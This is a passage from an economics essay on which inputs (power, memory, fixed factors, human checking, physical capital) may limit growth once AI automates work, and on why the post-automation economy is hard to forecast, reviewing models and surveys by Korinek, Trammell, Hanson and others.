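| Gas turbine | About 5 years |
| Transformer | 2–3 years |
| New chip factory | About 2 years |

In Texas, large customers waiting for a connection, most of them data centres, had asked for 63 gigawatts by December 2024 and over 230 by January 2026, compared with the state's record demand of 85. Developers will never build many of these projects, so the queue exaggerates the shortage. Some of the delay also comes from rules rather than equipment. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of stalled projects worldwide, including power plants and batteries, and estimates that better grid technology and more flexible rules could allow up to 1,600 of those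 gigawatts to connect.

Judging by prices, electricity itself is not yet limiting. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) compares US states and countries in Europe and Asia between 2019 and 2024, and finds that prices did not necessarily rise where demand grew.

AI companies could also afford to pay much more for electricity. An advanced data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, according to the IEA. At $45,000 per kilowatt, equipment that lasts five years costs $9,000 a year, while the electricity to run it constantly costs about $700 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total cost by only about 7 per cent. But if the equipment sits unconnected for a year, the owner loses $9,000 per kilowatt, about the cost of 13 years of electricity. This explains why some American developers are building their own gas plants, even though the IEA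 calculates that a reliable supply requires 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre uses.

Share prices are a rough guide to the second sign because they reflect expected profits. The IEA finds no general gain for energy companies from AI, but the value of some companies has become more closely tied to AI, including makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment, and some nuclear firms and energy start-ups.

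Computer memory showed clearer signs of scarcity than electricity did. Its price rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks' supply. The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least late 2027, and it expects the physical constraints on data centres in general to loosen after 2030.

Materials can cause similar trouble. Makers of advanced chips have no substitute for helium, and Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the 2026 conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants. Prices rose sharply, but chipmakers kept producing by drawing on stockpiles and other suppliers.

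Energy could still become a limit for the whole economy if AI keeps growing quickly. Data centres built for AI used roughly 150 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. If that grew by 50 per cent a year, it would match the whole world's current electricity use by about 2038. Better efficiency could delay that. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but that agent and video requests can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text requests.

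### How a fixed factor ends growth

Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor M, such as minerals or land, to their model:

Y = A × T^α × M^(1 − α)

T is the combined output of all the tasks that people and machines do, and 1 − α is the fixed factor's share of income. Once people's work is no longer scarce, a worker and a unit of capital earn the same amount. That amount falls as machines multiply, because each worker and machine has less of the fixed factor to work with. Owners stop adding capital when the return just covers wear and the compensation they require for delaying consumption, and growth ends.

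How soon that happens depends on the fixed factor's share. The table shows how far the economy can grow before the return on capital halves, if machines do nearly all the work and technology stays the same.

| Fixed factor's share of income | Growth in capital | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,024-fold | 512-fold |
| 20% | 32-fold | 16-fold |
| 30% | 10-fold | 5-fold |
| 50% | 4-fold | 2-fold |

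Wages halve in every row, even in the one where output grows 512-fold.

The fixed factor also affects wages during the transition. Without it, wages rise indefinitely in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, where some tasks always need people. When a fixed factor receives 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25. Investment slows as its return falls, so capital can no longer keep up with automation.

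Here an input can stop long-run growth without ever passing the 1 per cent test or taking a larger share of income. If M's share is 10 per cent, 1 per cent more of it raises output by only 0.1 per cent at first, so M never counts as the limiting input. But the extra M also makes more investment worthwhile, and once owners have made that investment, output is 1 per cent higher. If σ between M and everything else were below 1, M's share would rise and it would eventually pass the test.

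Korinek and Suh hold technology constant in this version. They expect both faster research and fixed factors to matter, but do not combine them in one model.

### Why fixed factors change the answer on wages

Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, prove that, under certain assumptions, workers as a group gain from better technology if production needs only labour and capital that industry can reproduce. The main assumptions are that doubling all inputs doubles output, markets are competitive, and the interest rate stays constant.

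Suppose an economy produces 100 with 300 units of capital, which cost 10 per cent a year in interest and wear. Capital receives 30 and workers receive 70. An invention then raises output to 110. Owners of capital can't keep the gain, because savers will supply more capital at the same 10 per cent and compete away any higher return. Capital still receives 30, so workers receive 80. If firms add more machines, the extra machines earn only what they add to output.

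With several kinds of goods and workers, the average wage still rises as long as investment goods, such as machines, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Some groups of workers can lose, but at least one must gain. If workers can move freely between occupations, every group gains.

The constant interest rate is the weakest assumption for an economy with very capable machines. If the invention raises the yearly cost of capital from 10 to 14 per cent by making capital more valuable, capital receives 42 and workers only 68. Something like this happens in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, where the return on capital jumps and wages collapse even though no factor is fixed. Caselli and Manning also compare economies only after they have settled, so their result doesn't rule out losses during the transition.

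A fixed factor undermines the argument even if the interest rate stays constant. In the example, the 80 left after paying for capital now has to cover rent on that factor as well as wages, so workers may not get more than before. Caselli and Manning make this point themselves, using the example of a rare earth that robots might need, whose owners could take the whole gain.

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) argues that when only people work, wages can't stay below the cost of feeding a worker, because the population would shrink until labour was scarce again. If machines can replace people completely, wages can stay as low as the cost of running a machine, which could be much less.

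Competition for land could push wages below the cost of food. Suppose a plot can either grow food for one person or hold solar panels that power machines doing the work of ten. If the machines themselves cost half a human wage for each worker they replace, the plot can earn five wages as a solar farm. The owner would then grow food only if it sold for at least five wages, so a worker could buy at most a fifth of the food they need. This happens only if all suitable land is already in use, because panels on spare land don't raise the price of food.

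Barnett expects new technology to hold wages up, perhaps for many years after machines can do everything. He argues that this can't last forever, because even 1 per cent growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That is convincing about the very long run but almost irrelevant to this century. His case for an earlier fall in wages depends on AI workers multiplying faster than railways and factories, and investment can relieve the resulting shortage. He guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100, but neither number comes from a model. He also stresses that people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

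Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, identifies which assumptions determine how wages change. He supposes that machines can produce everything by themselves and that capital becomes very plentiful.

| If doubling labour and capital | Machines replace people, but more capital still makes people somewhat more productive | Machines replace people perfectly |
|---|---|---|
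| less than doubles output | Wages could rise or fall | Wages fall |
| exactly doubles output | Wages rise | Wages could rise or fall |
| more than doubles output | Wages rise | Wages rise |

An economy with fixed factors belongs in the first row. Trammell thinks their effect is weak for now, because natural resources receive a small share of income. If σ is below 1, today's share would be a poor guide to a much larger economy. In a comment on the post, Barnett wrote that his conditions for falling wages were almost exactly the same as Trammell's, so the two disagree mainly in emphasis.

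Trammell's table assumes that all capital is alike. He points out that wages can also fall without any fixed factor if owners move capital to uses that don't help workers. Suppose there are two ways to produce the same goods. Machines alone make a units of output per unit of capital, and people with equipment make b × √(capital × labour). Owners divide their capital so that it earns the same in both, which gives

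wage = b² / (4a)

If machines become twice as productive and nothing else changes, owners take equipment away from people and the wage halves. To keep the wage steady, b has to improve half as fast as a. Trammell thinks this effect is important enough that he may be more pessimistic about wages than Barnett is.

Trammell also criticises the level at which wages settle in Korinek and Suh's calculations. They extend today's production formula to a world of perfect substitutes in one particular way, and he shows that other ways that are just as reasonable could give almost any wage. This makes their estimates of how far wages fall less reliable, but it doesn't change the effect of a fixed factor.

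### Human checking

People's time for checking is another input that industry can't easily expand. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that it will hold back growth once intelligence is cheap. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking it is

wage of an expert × time until the result is known / expert's experience

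In the middle term, Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait until the outcome of the work is known, not only the hours an expert spends reading, because whoever approves the work is responsible for it until then. A programmer learns within seconds whether code runs, but an investor may wait ten years to learn whether a company was a good choice.

They then sort tasks into four zones, according to whether a machine is cheaper than a person and whether the buyer will pay the cost of checking. The examples here are only illustrations.

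| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: a short program with good tests | Runaway risk zone: a ten-year business strategy |
| **Hard to automate** | Artisan zone: fitting a kitchen | Pure tacit zone: calming a feud between two departments |

In the runaway risk zone, a firm saves money by using unchecked machine work, while much of the harm from mistakes may fall on others or appear years later. Catalini and colleagues expect this zone to grow as computing gets cheaper.

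They also expect checking to become more expensive, because people learn to check by doing routine work. In the simplest version of their model, the stock of experience is proportional to the time people spend on routine work and simulated practice combined. If routine work falls from 40 to 10 per cent of people's time and practice stays at 10 per cent, experience eventually falls by 60 per cent. Checking then costs two and a half times as much at the same wage. More practice could prevent this, and AI could make the practice better.

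AI could check the work of other AI, but Catalini and colleagues object that the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks. Suppose a machine makes a mistake in 10 per cent of reports. A checker with unrelated weaknesses that catches nine mistakes in ten leaves errors in 1 per cent of reports. If similar training makes the checker miss six in ten, errors remain in 6 per cent. The firm may not notice the difference, because it records only the mistakes the checker caught, so it has good reason to test checkers on known errors. However, Catalini and colleagues assume a large penalty for shared blind spots and do not measure it.

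Their production formula does not by itself support their claim that checking caps the value of AI. The formula combines human judgement with checked machine work at a σ of 1. As long as people can check a constant share of tasks, output keeps rising with the amount of machine work. Output is capped only if this share shrinks towards zero or σ is below 1.

Computer-checked proofs are the hardest case for the claim. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so it doesn't matter how long the proof is or whether a person or an AI wrote it. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but the statement may be one line long even when the proof has thousands. Catalini and colleagues accept that such "easy verification" is safe. They count any checking that a machine can measure as ordinary machine work, so human checking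 is by their definition whatever remains. Their argument therefore depends on how much remains, which they don't estimate.

Sampling can reduce the amount of checking further. The few hundred error-free checks in Lijo's example give the same assurance whether the machine has written ten thousand drafts or ten million. That assurance is enough for routine invoices, but not for work where a rare mistake could bankrupt the firm.

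If human checking became the limiting input, the pay of experienced reviewers would rise much faster than other pay, and finished machine work would pile up awaiting approval. Firms that skipped the checks would hide both signs, so losses and insurance claims from unchecked work would also be worth watching.

### Experiments, buildings and the saturation of intelligence

Catalini and colleagues' other example of easy verification is protein folding, in which AI predicts the shape of a molecule. Confirming the shape in a laboratory takes equipment and time, so it is much less like checking a proof than they suggest. Much of science and engineering has the same problem, because testing an answer means waiting for physical processes to run.

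Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row, each with one month of thinking and two months of waiting. If an AI did the thinking instantly, the project would take 20 months instead of 30. The remaining 20 months are all waiting, which faster thinking can't reduce. But if the AI also chose its experiments well enough to need only five, the project would take 10 months.

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings paper by Kording and Marinescu (2025), applies this idea to the whole economy. It divides production into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people could do remotely, and a physical sector, which includes surgery and classroom teaching because someone has to be there. The two sectors are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.6, so physical production sets a ceiling on output.

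That ceiling may be high. With the paper's σ, if physical production receives 30 per cent of income, unlimited intelligence multiplies output by about six, which equals about 90 years of growth at 2 per cent a year. Output is multiplied by 2.8 if the share is 50 per cent, and by 1.7 if it is 70 per cent. The paper measures physical work by the share of American workers who need to use their feet or legs in their jobs, which is about 30 per cent. The physical sector's share of income would be larger if it included the earnings of buildings and machines.

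The evidence for saturation is mixed. No one has measured σ between the two sectors, so Kording and Marinescu borrow an estimate for capital and labour in American factories. Their stronger evidence is that information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to growth, even though computing became enormously cheaper. Their finding that the very highest earners score slightly lower on cognitive tests than those just below them is weaker evidence, because pay depends on much besides intelligence. They also cite small time savings from chatbots, but those figures predate capable agents.

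Wages behave differently here than with a fixed factor, because people still do some of the scarce physical work. In the baseline, where the amount of AI stays constant, wages rise and then fall as people crowd into physical jobs. If the amount of AI doubles every six months, wages rise for as long as intelligence tasks are being automated and then level off.

These simulations keep physical capital constant, which is reasonable for a few years but not for decades. Machines that think well could also design robots and factories, and the ceiling would rise as firms built them. Growth would then be limited by how fast physical capital can reproduce itself. If a set of factories needs two years to build a second set, capacity can't grow by more than about 41 per cent a year, however good the planning is. Robot prices have fallen far more slowly than computing prices. Kording and Marinescu report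 that the average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, or roughly 5 per cent a year.

### One limiting input or a sequence

The limiting input will probably change over time rather than stay the same, as is already happening in the AI industry. The IEA reports that packaging, the final stage of chip production, held back AI servers in 2025, and that memory was also holding them back by early 2026. Grid connections and turbines take longer to expand than either. Suppose a developer has enough chips for 100 data centres, power for 80 and memory for 60. It can run only 60. More memory would raise that to 80, at which point power would become the limit. More chips would not help at either stage.

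For the whole economy, equipment and grid connections will probably limit growth first, followed by robots, factories and the physical work that machines still can't do. Land and other fixed factors should become limits later, because they receive a small share of income today and the economy can grow a great deal before they stop it. New technology may also reduce the need for them, as coal did when woodland was scarce. Human checking has no single place in this order, because it could hold back medicine or business strategy for decades but hardly affect mathematics.

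The order in which these limits are reached affects workers' wages. While the economy lacks enough workers for physical tasks, wages can rise even if machines do all the cognitive work. If machines later become able to do those physical tasks too and compete with people for land and energy, growth can lower wages instead of raising them.

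## Why the economy after the crossing is hard to model

Growth after the crossing could raise wages or lower them, depending on which input runs short and when. One response is that economists can't model such an economy. The argument has five premises:

1. Economists have measured how economies behave only while human labour was the limiting input.
2. Output after the crossing depends on quantities that past data barely constrain.
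3. Small differences in those quantities change the outcome in kind.
4. Nobody knows which input will become limiting.
5. Those who decide, own and consume may change, so a model can't hold preferences fixed.

These premises might support only the conclusion that point forecasts will fail, in which case forecasters could still give ranges, or they might support the much stronger conclusion that nothing at all can be said about the economy after the crossing.

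### Measurements from a different economy

Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe a move from an economy where human intelligence is "the bottleneck factor" to one where intelligence is abundant and easy to reproduce. Nearly all economic statistics come from the first kind of economy, so they record how firms hired and people saved when no machine could do most of the thinking.

Economists call the general form of this worry the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. Lucas objected to using estimates of how an economy behaved in the past to predict the effects of a new policy. People adapt their behaviour to the conditions they expect, so if a policy changes those conditions, their behaviour changes too and the old estimates no longer apply.

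One of his examples concerns inflation. A business that sees the price of its product rise can't tell at once whether demand for the product has grown or all prices are rising. It therefore treats only a fraction of any surprise as real demand:

variance of relative prices / (variance of relative prices + variance of the general price level)

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is a half. Unexpected inflation then leads businesses to produce more, and an economist studying the records would find that output rises with inflation. But if a government kept inflation permanently higher to exploit this, businesses would come to expect it and produce no more than before. If the government also made inflation more erratic, so that the second variance tripled, the fraction would fall to a quarter, and even unexpected inflation would have only half its earlier effect on output.

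The crossing could make estimates of σ between capital and labour unreliable in a similar way, because economists base them partly on how firms responded to past wage changes. Firms with more capable machines might respond quite differently.

Lucas's argument applies directly to choices such as how much to save or study, but only by analogy to σ. He was writing about policy, and in a footnote he set technological change apart as something that probably shifts production more or less at random.

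The usual answer to Lucas is to build models from tastes, technology and the economy's resources, the "deep parameters" that policy shouldn't affect. The blog post *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) disputes that this makes a model immune. This approach would help even less here, because the crossing changes technology and resources directly and, if the fifth premise is right, may change tastes too.

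We have more evidence than the first premise implies. Machines became the cheaper source of calculation long ago, and the small share of income that computers have earned since then is some evidence about what happens when a kind of thinking becomes nearly free. This evidence is limited because people still did the rest of the thinking.

### Small changes and very large ones

The second premise is easiest to see with σ. The table uses the CES formula to show how much output rises when only cognitive labour increases, assuming cognitive labour earns a third of all income to begin with.

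| σ | 10% more cognitive labour | 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.0% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 3.2% | 192% |

Output statistics are far too imprecise to distinguish these three economies after the small increase, but after the large increase the third economy gains ten times as much as the first.

Income shares are more informative about σ. After the 10 per cent increase, the share of cognitive labour would fall from 33.3 to 28.6 per cent if σ is 0.3, but only to 32.6 per cent if σ is 0.75. So the data constrain σ for small changes. But to use the estimate for a thousandfold increase, we have to assume that σ stays constant throughout, which we can't test with past data.

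The third premise is that such uncertainties can decide what kind of economy results. The clearest example is a variant of Hanson's model in which technology improves with experience instead of at a fixed rate. Growth then settles at

g = αn / (1 − β − φ − γ/(1 − ψ))

Here α, β and γ are the exponents for human labour, ordinary capital and computers, and n is population growth. φ and ψ measure learning. General technology improves by φ per cent when total past output is 1 per cent higher, and the price of computers falls by ψ per cent when the total number ever made is 1 per cent higher. Hanson sets φ at 0.23 and ψ at 0.89, which reproduces the familiar doubling time of 16 years.

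He then moves a little of production from people to computers, so that α falls and γ rises by the same amount. (The 0.245 row applies his formulas to a case he doesn't report.)

| Human labour's exponent | Doubling time with fixed progress | Doubling time with learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 years | 16 years |
| 0.245 | 15 years | 8 years |
| 0.241 | 14 years | 13 months |
| 0.24 | 14 years | no steady growth |

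In the last row the denominator is negative, so output growth keeps accelerating even though machines have taken over only 4 per cent of what people did.

The denominator is so sensitive because its computer term is divided by 1 − ψ, which is 0.11. Each hundredth that moves from people to computers therefore lowers the denominator by about nine hundredths, which is more than its starting value. The exact value of ψ matters just as much. If it were 0.88 instead of 0.89, the economy in the last row would have a steady growth rate of 18 per cent. It seems unlikely that anyone could measure ψ that precisely.

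However, the formula gives only the rate at which growth eventually settles, and near the dividing line growth takes a very long time to settle. Suppose an economy growing at 4.3 per cent switches to the shares in either of the last two rows and stays there. In both cases, solving the equations year by year shows growth rising to about 5 per cent at once and to roughly 6 or 7 per cent after fifty years. The difference in kind between the two cases would take centuries to become obvious.

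Growth would accelerate much sooner if machines went on to take over most of the remaining work. For this century, then, how much work machines take over matters more than whether the economy has passed the tipping point. Forecasts could still be far off, but the difficulty is the ordinary one of estimating a large, uncertain quantity.

### Which input, and whose preferences

Korinek and Suh write that it is hard to predict which scarce factors will matter most in an economy run by AGI. Even whether an input counts as fixed depends on the period. They point out that economists treated labour as fixed in the industrial age because raising people took so long.

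A modeller can make some progress without knowing which input is limiting, because long-run growth depends on how fast that input's supply can expand. The modeller can work out what happens if the supply grows by nothing, by 2 per cent or by 40 per cent a year, whether the input is copper or transformers. But who earns the income still depends on what the input is.

Growth may also be limited by something other than a physical input. In a 1998 essay summarised in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, Hanson describes two modes of growth. In the familiar slow mode, the return on investment depends on how much people want to be paid for waiting. In the fast mode, there are more good investments than the world's wealth can fund.

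The owners' preferences can therefore affect growth as much as technology does. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, a fully automated economy eventually grows at

(A − ρ − δ) / η

A is the amount a unit of capital produces in a year, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, ρ measures the owners' impatience, and η measures how strongly they prefer to consume similar amounts every year. Korinek and Suh set these at 0.5, 0.1, 0.04 and 2. In the table, only the owners' behavior changes.

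| Owners' behaviour | Share of output invested | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Strong preference for even consumption (η = 4) | 38% | 9% |
| Korinek and Suh's case (η = 2) | 56% | 18% |
| Weak preference for even consumption (η = 1) | 92% | 36% |
| Owners consume nothing | 100% | 40% |

AI systems that owned capital might consume nothing, and so might a company they ran, though few people would. Economists usually infer preferences from how people behave, but human behavior would be no guide to the preferences of such systems or companies.

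*On the emergence of history's reins*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas's essay on what they call the Choice Transition, gives a broader reason to expect such a change. It begins by asking how someone would have explained the course of the world at different times. The best explanation would have been physics ten billion years ago, evolution ten million years ago, and culture ten thousand years ago. Each gave rise to the next with no foresight of where it would lead.

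Cotton-Barratt and Douglas argue that markets, competition and old institutions still shape the long run more than anyone's plans do, even though people have foresight. The Choice Transition would come when some person, group or AI system could steer well enough to decide which new forces emerge. That actor would have to understand the long-run effects of its actions, care about them and be able to coordinate. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think this transition is very likely at some point, and that AI might bring it sooner by improving foresight and coordination or by concentrating power. The actor could be a world republic, a dictator or a coalition of AI systems, and could have almost any values.

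If they are right, an economist can't treat preferences as given, because whoever is in control could change them or override the market. The essay also describes the opposite possibility, in which competition between AI-run companies is so intense that only those devoted to efficiency and growth survive. Companies today can pursue their owners' values partly because competition is imperfect.

That second possibility would make economic behaviour easier to predict, since the survivors would invest nearly everything and the last row of the table would be a fair approximation. The fifth premise is therefore stronger if power becomes concentrated than if competition gets fiercer. The history in the essay also supports this premise less than it may seem to, because evolution was still bound by the laws of physics, and a new kind of decision-maker would still have to obtain energy and materials.

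### Vinge's opaque wall

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the best-known claim that the future beyond machine superintelligence can't be foreseen. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival a singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology had already run into "an opaque wall across the future".

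Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can try out actions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines that could do this faster still would be as different from people as people are from animals. In *Singularity*, a message to a mailing list, Vinge (1998) compared the likely change to the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish.

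The analogy is a good reason to doubt that we could follow such a machine's reasoning, but a much weaker reason to think we could predict nothing about its economy. A visitor to a chip factory may understand none of the work and still know that it will stop without electricity. Vinge himself made an economic prediction about the new world, since he expected it to have plenty of uses for machines of merely human ability.

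In the same 1998 debate, Vinge restated his claim more cautiously, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found little to object to in that wording but disputed the timing. He wrote that most people would agree the world may be hard to imagine after another billion years of technology, whereas Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

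Hanson took Vinge to mean that faster processors bring faster progress, and he gave two counterexamples. Growth sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years without brains running any faster, and it hardly sped up in the past century even though computers did. The second example is less convincing if people were the limiting input throughout, because faster computers would then have added little to growth. In another post, Hanson pointed out that prediction always gets harder further into the future. The claim that it fails beyond a special date is much stronger and needs its own argument.

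### What theory can still establish

Hanson's broader reply was to keep using economics. He described his model as standard economic tools applied to the non-standard assumption that computers become cheap and capable enough to replace most human labour. In IEEE Spectrum he predicted a break more dramatic than the arrival of farming or industry, and he used economics to analyse that too.

The basic tools require only that owners seek higher returns and firms choose cheaper inputs, which could remain true whoever the owners are. Economists can also replace assumptions that fail. They have had to rethink their assumptions several times before, according to a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), which lists eight major ones that AI may reshape. But standard tools don't supply the missing numbers. Hanson used them to derive a steady doubling time of 18 months, but when he included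 learning, he found no steady growth.

Some conclusions need fewer numbers, such as Restrepo's result that output eventually grows as fast as compute. That result doesn't depend on σ, so it is a good answer to much of the second premise. It doesn't answer the fourth, because he assumes that compute, or a bundle of compute and energy, can keep growing. He also accepts that future preferences will help determine which kinds of work are bottlenecks.

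Korinek and Suh calculate bounds instead of predicting how much people will save. They work out what happens in two extreme cases. In one, capital never grows. In the other, owners instantly build up capital until its return is just enough to cover depreciation and compensate them for waiting (14 per cent a year with the paper's figures). Actual output and wages must lie between the two, because automation makes capital more valuable and no owner would invest beyond the second point.

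The table applies their formulas to the economy they simulate, where σ is 0.5 and machines can do 61 per cent of tasks at the start. Output and wages both begin at 100.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 119 to 164 | 83 to 157 |
| 80% | 131 to 337 | 44 to 296 |
| 90% | 131 to 1,230 | 36 to 980 |
| 99% | 131 to 111,000 | 36 to 81,000 |
| 100% | 131 or more, with no upper limit | exactly 36 |

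At 70 per cent, the bounds on output are narrow enough to be useful, but the bounds on wages don't show whether wages rise or fall. By 99 per cent, both are almost useless. If machines can do everything, output has no upper bound, but the wage is completely predictable because a worker is worth exactly as much as a unit of capital, however much capital there is.

The bounds hold however strongly owners prefer even consumption, although the upper bounds depend on owners' impatience. This weakens the fifth premise but doesn't remove it. The calculation also assumes constant technology, no fixed factor and a known σ, and nobody knows what share of such small tasks machines can do. The real uncertainty is therefore wider than the range in any row of the table.

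### Which conclusion the argument supports

The five premises make a strong case against point forecasts. To predict growth in 2060, a forecaster would need to know σ at quantities no economy has ever had, the growth rate of an unidentified limiting input, and the saving habits of owners who may not be human. An error in any of these could change the forecast severalfold.

Modelers can still give ranges, provided that each comes with its assumptions. Korinek and Suh's bounds are a good example because anyone who doubts an assumption can change it and recalculate. Ranges drawn directly from history are harder to defend. Econlib (2008) quotes Hanson's suggestion that, if a new transition resembled the past two, growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold and the economy would take a week to a month to double. (With his starting doubling time of 15 years, those factors actually give three weeks to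 three months.) Two transitions are a very small sample, and in neither could machines replace human thinking, so the first premise counts heavily against this method.

The premises do not show that nothing can be said about the economy after the crossing, and the third partly counts against that conclusion. We know that a small shift from human labour to computers could make the difference between steady and accelerating growth only because Hanson derived it from a model. Anyone who accepts the third premise on that basis already accepts that economic reasoning can tell us something about that economy.

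Despite his critique, Lucas thought economists could predict the effects of a new policy if people understood its rules and past data showed how behaviour depends on such rules. He also wrote that the critique has "only occasional significance" for short-term forecasts. Forecasters in his day regularly corrected their models by the average of their recent errors, and they did well.

The same method could work for a while during a transition to machine labour. Suppose the trend rate of growth drifts at random, typically by 0.2 percentage points a year. This would barely affect a forecast for next year, but after 25 years the trend could easily be a percentage point higher or lower. If a single new model let firms automate many tasks at once, the drift would no longer be small, and even next year's forecast could fail.

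## How existing forecasts differ and how past ones have fared

Published forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differ widely. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by less than 1 per cent over ten years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI is likely to bring a century of technological progress in under ten years. Most of the gap comes from a few assumptions about how much work AI will do and how far it will speed up research.

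### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues built their task model of the US economy to compare such assumptions, and they attach no probabilities to their three scenarios. The Anthropic Institute, which is part of the company that develops Claude, published the model in September 2026.

Each scenario needs five inputs about AI, which are the first five rows of the table below. Two more describe how easily displaced workers change occupation and how fast other employers hire. The first three inputs determine the productivity gain:

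productivity gain ≈ labour share × tasks affected × how often firms use AI × gain per use

In the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 per cent. (The 0.45 is a logarithm and corresponds to a gain of 57 per cent.)

| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often firms use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
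| Productivity gain per use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Uses in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
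| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Each of the first three inputs differs by at most a factor of three between the modest and extreme scenarios, but their product differs by a factor of 20. Two people who disagree only moderately about what AI can do, how fast firms adopt it and how much it helps can therefore expect very different economies.

In the extreme scenario, productivity is only 13 per cent higher than without AI. More of the GDP gain comes from a capital stock that is 56 per cent larger, so the results depend on how much more savers invest when returns rise. If their response were only a third as strong as assumed, the average wage would end up 9 per cent below its path without AI instead of 10 per cent above it.

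In the extreme scenario, capital earns 55 per cent of income in 2030, so labour is no longer the limiting input by the 1 per cent test, even though AI does only 30 per cent of the economy's tasks. The model doesn't separate compute from buildings and other equipment, so it can't show which kind of capital replaces labour as the limiting input.

It also leaves out recessions, financial crises and advances in robotics. The robotics omission is the main reason Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, because the assumption that AI affects only cognitive work would be hard to defend after that.

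The treatment of research probably makes the extreme scenario too cautious. Research spending in the model rises in proportion to GDP, so it ends up about a third higher than without AI, but this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030. New ideas improve AI only through the improvements that the scenario assumes from the start. Korinek and colleagues describe their research effects as a likely lower bound.

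They also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026, asking when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a new kind of job. They ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was a GDP 8.6 per cent higher in 2030, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of the results ranged from 3 to 19 per cent.

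These are not the public's own forecasts of GDP, and only 3,259 people answered all five questions. The individual answers better show how divided people are. 39 per cent expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40 per cent say it never will. About 30 per cent think AI will save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 per cent think it will at least halve the time those tasks take.

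### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so low

Karger and colleagues put Acemoglu's estimate at about 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. His calculation is much like the one above. He took 19.9 per cent of tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that firms could profitably automate 23 per cent of those within ten years (the figure for computer vision). Multiplying these shares by a cost saving of 27 per cent and a labour share of 57 per cent gives 0.7 per cent over the decade.

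That matches the productivity gain in the modest scenario, where AI does 4 per cent of tasks, but the modest scenario reaches it by 2030.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) repeats the calculation with a gain of 175 per cent per task, projected from experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, and gets about 20 per cent over ten years. Better AI explains only part of the difference, because the paper also leaves out the 23 per cent and treats the productivity gain as a cost saving. A worker who becomes 175 per cent more productive does the same job in 64 per cent less time, so an employer can save at most 64 per cent of the wage. Correcting this and restoring the 23 per cent lowers the result to about 1.7 per cent.

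The 23 per cent is the weakest number in Acemoglu's estimate. It applies to vision systems that firms had to build for particular tasks, whereas one language model can do many kinds of work. Without it, his other figures would give about 3 per cent. Goldman Sachs assumed widespread adoption and estimated a 7 per cent rise in world GDP over ten years, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026).

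### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in each group expected US growth of about 2.5 per cent a year. Growth in 2025 was 2.4 per cent (Marginal Revolution, *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, 2026).

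On average, the economists gave a 61 per cent chance to moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030. "Rapid" meant AI that surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably. Even with rapid progress, they expected economic growth of only 3.5 per cent a year by 2050, with 55 per cent of adults working or looking for work, down from 62 per cent now.

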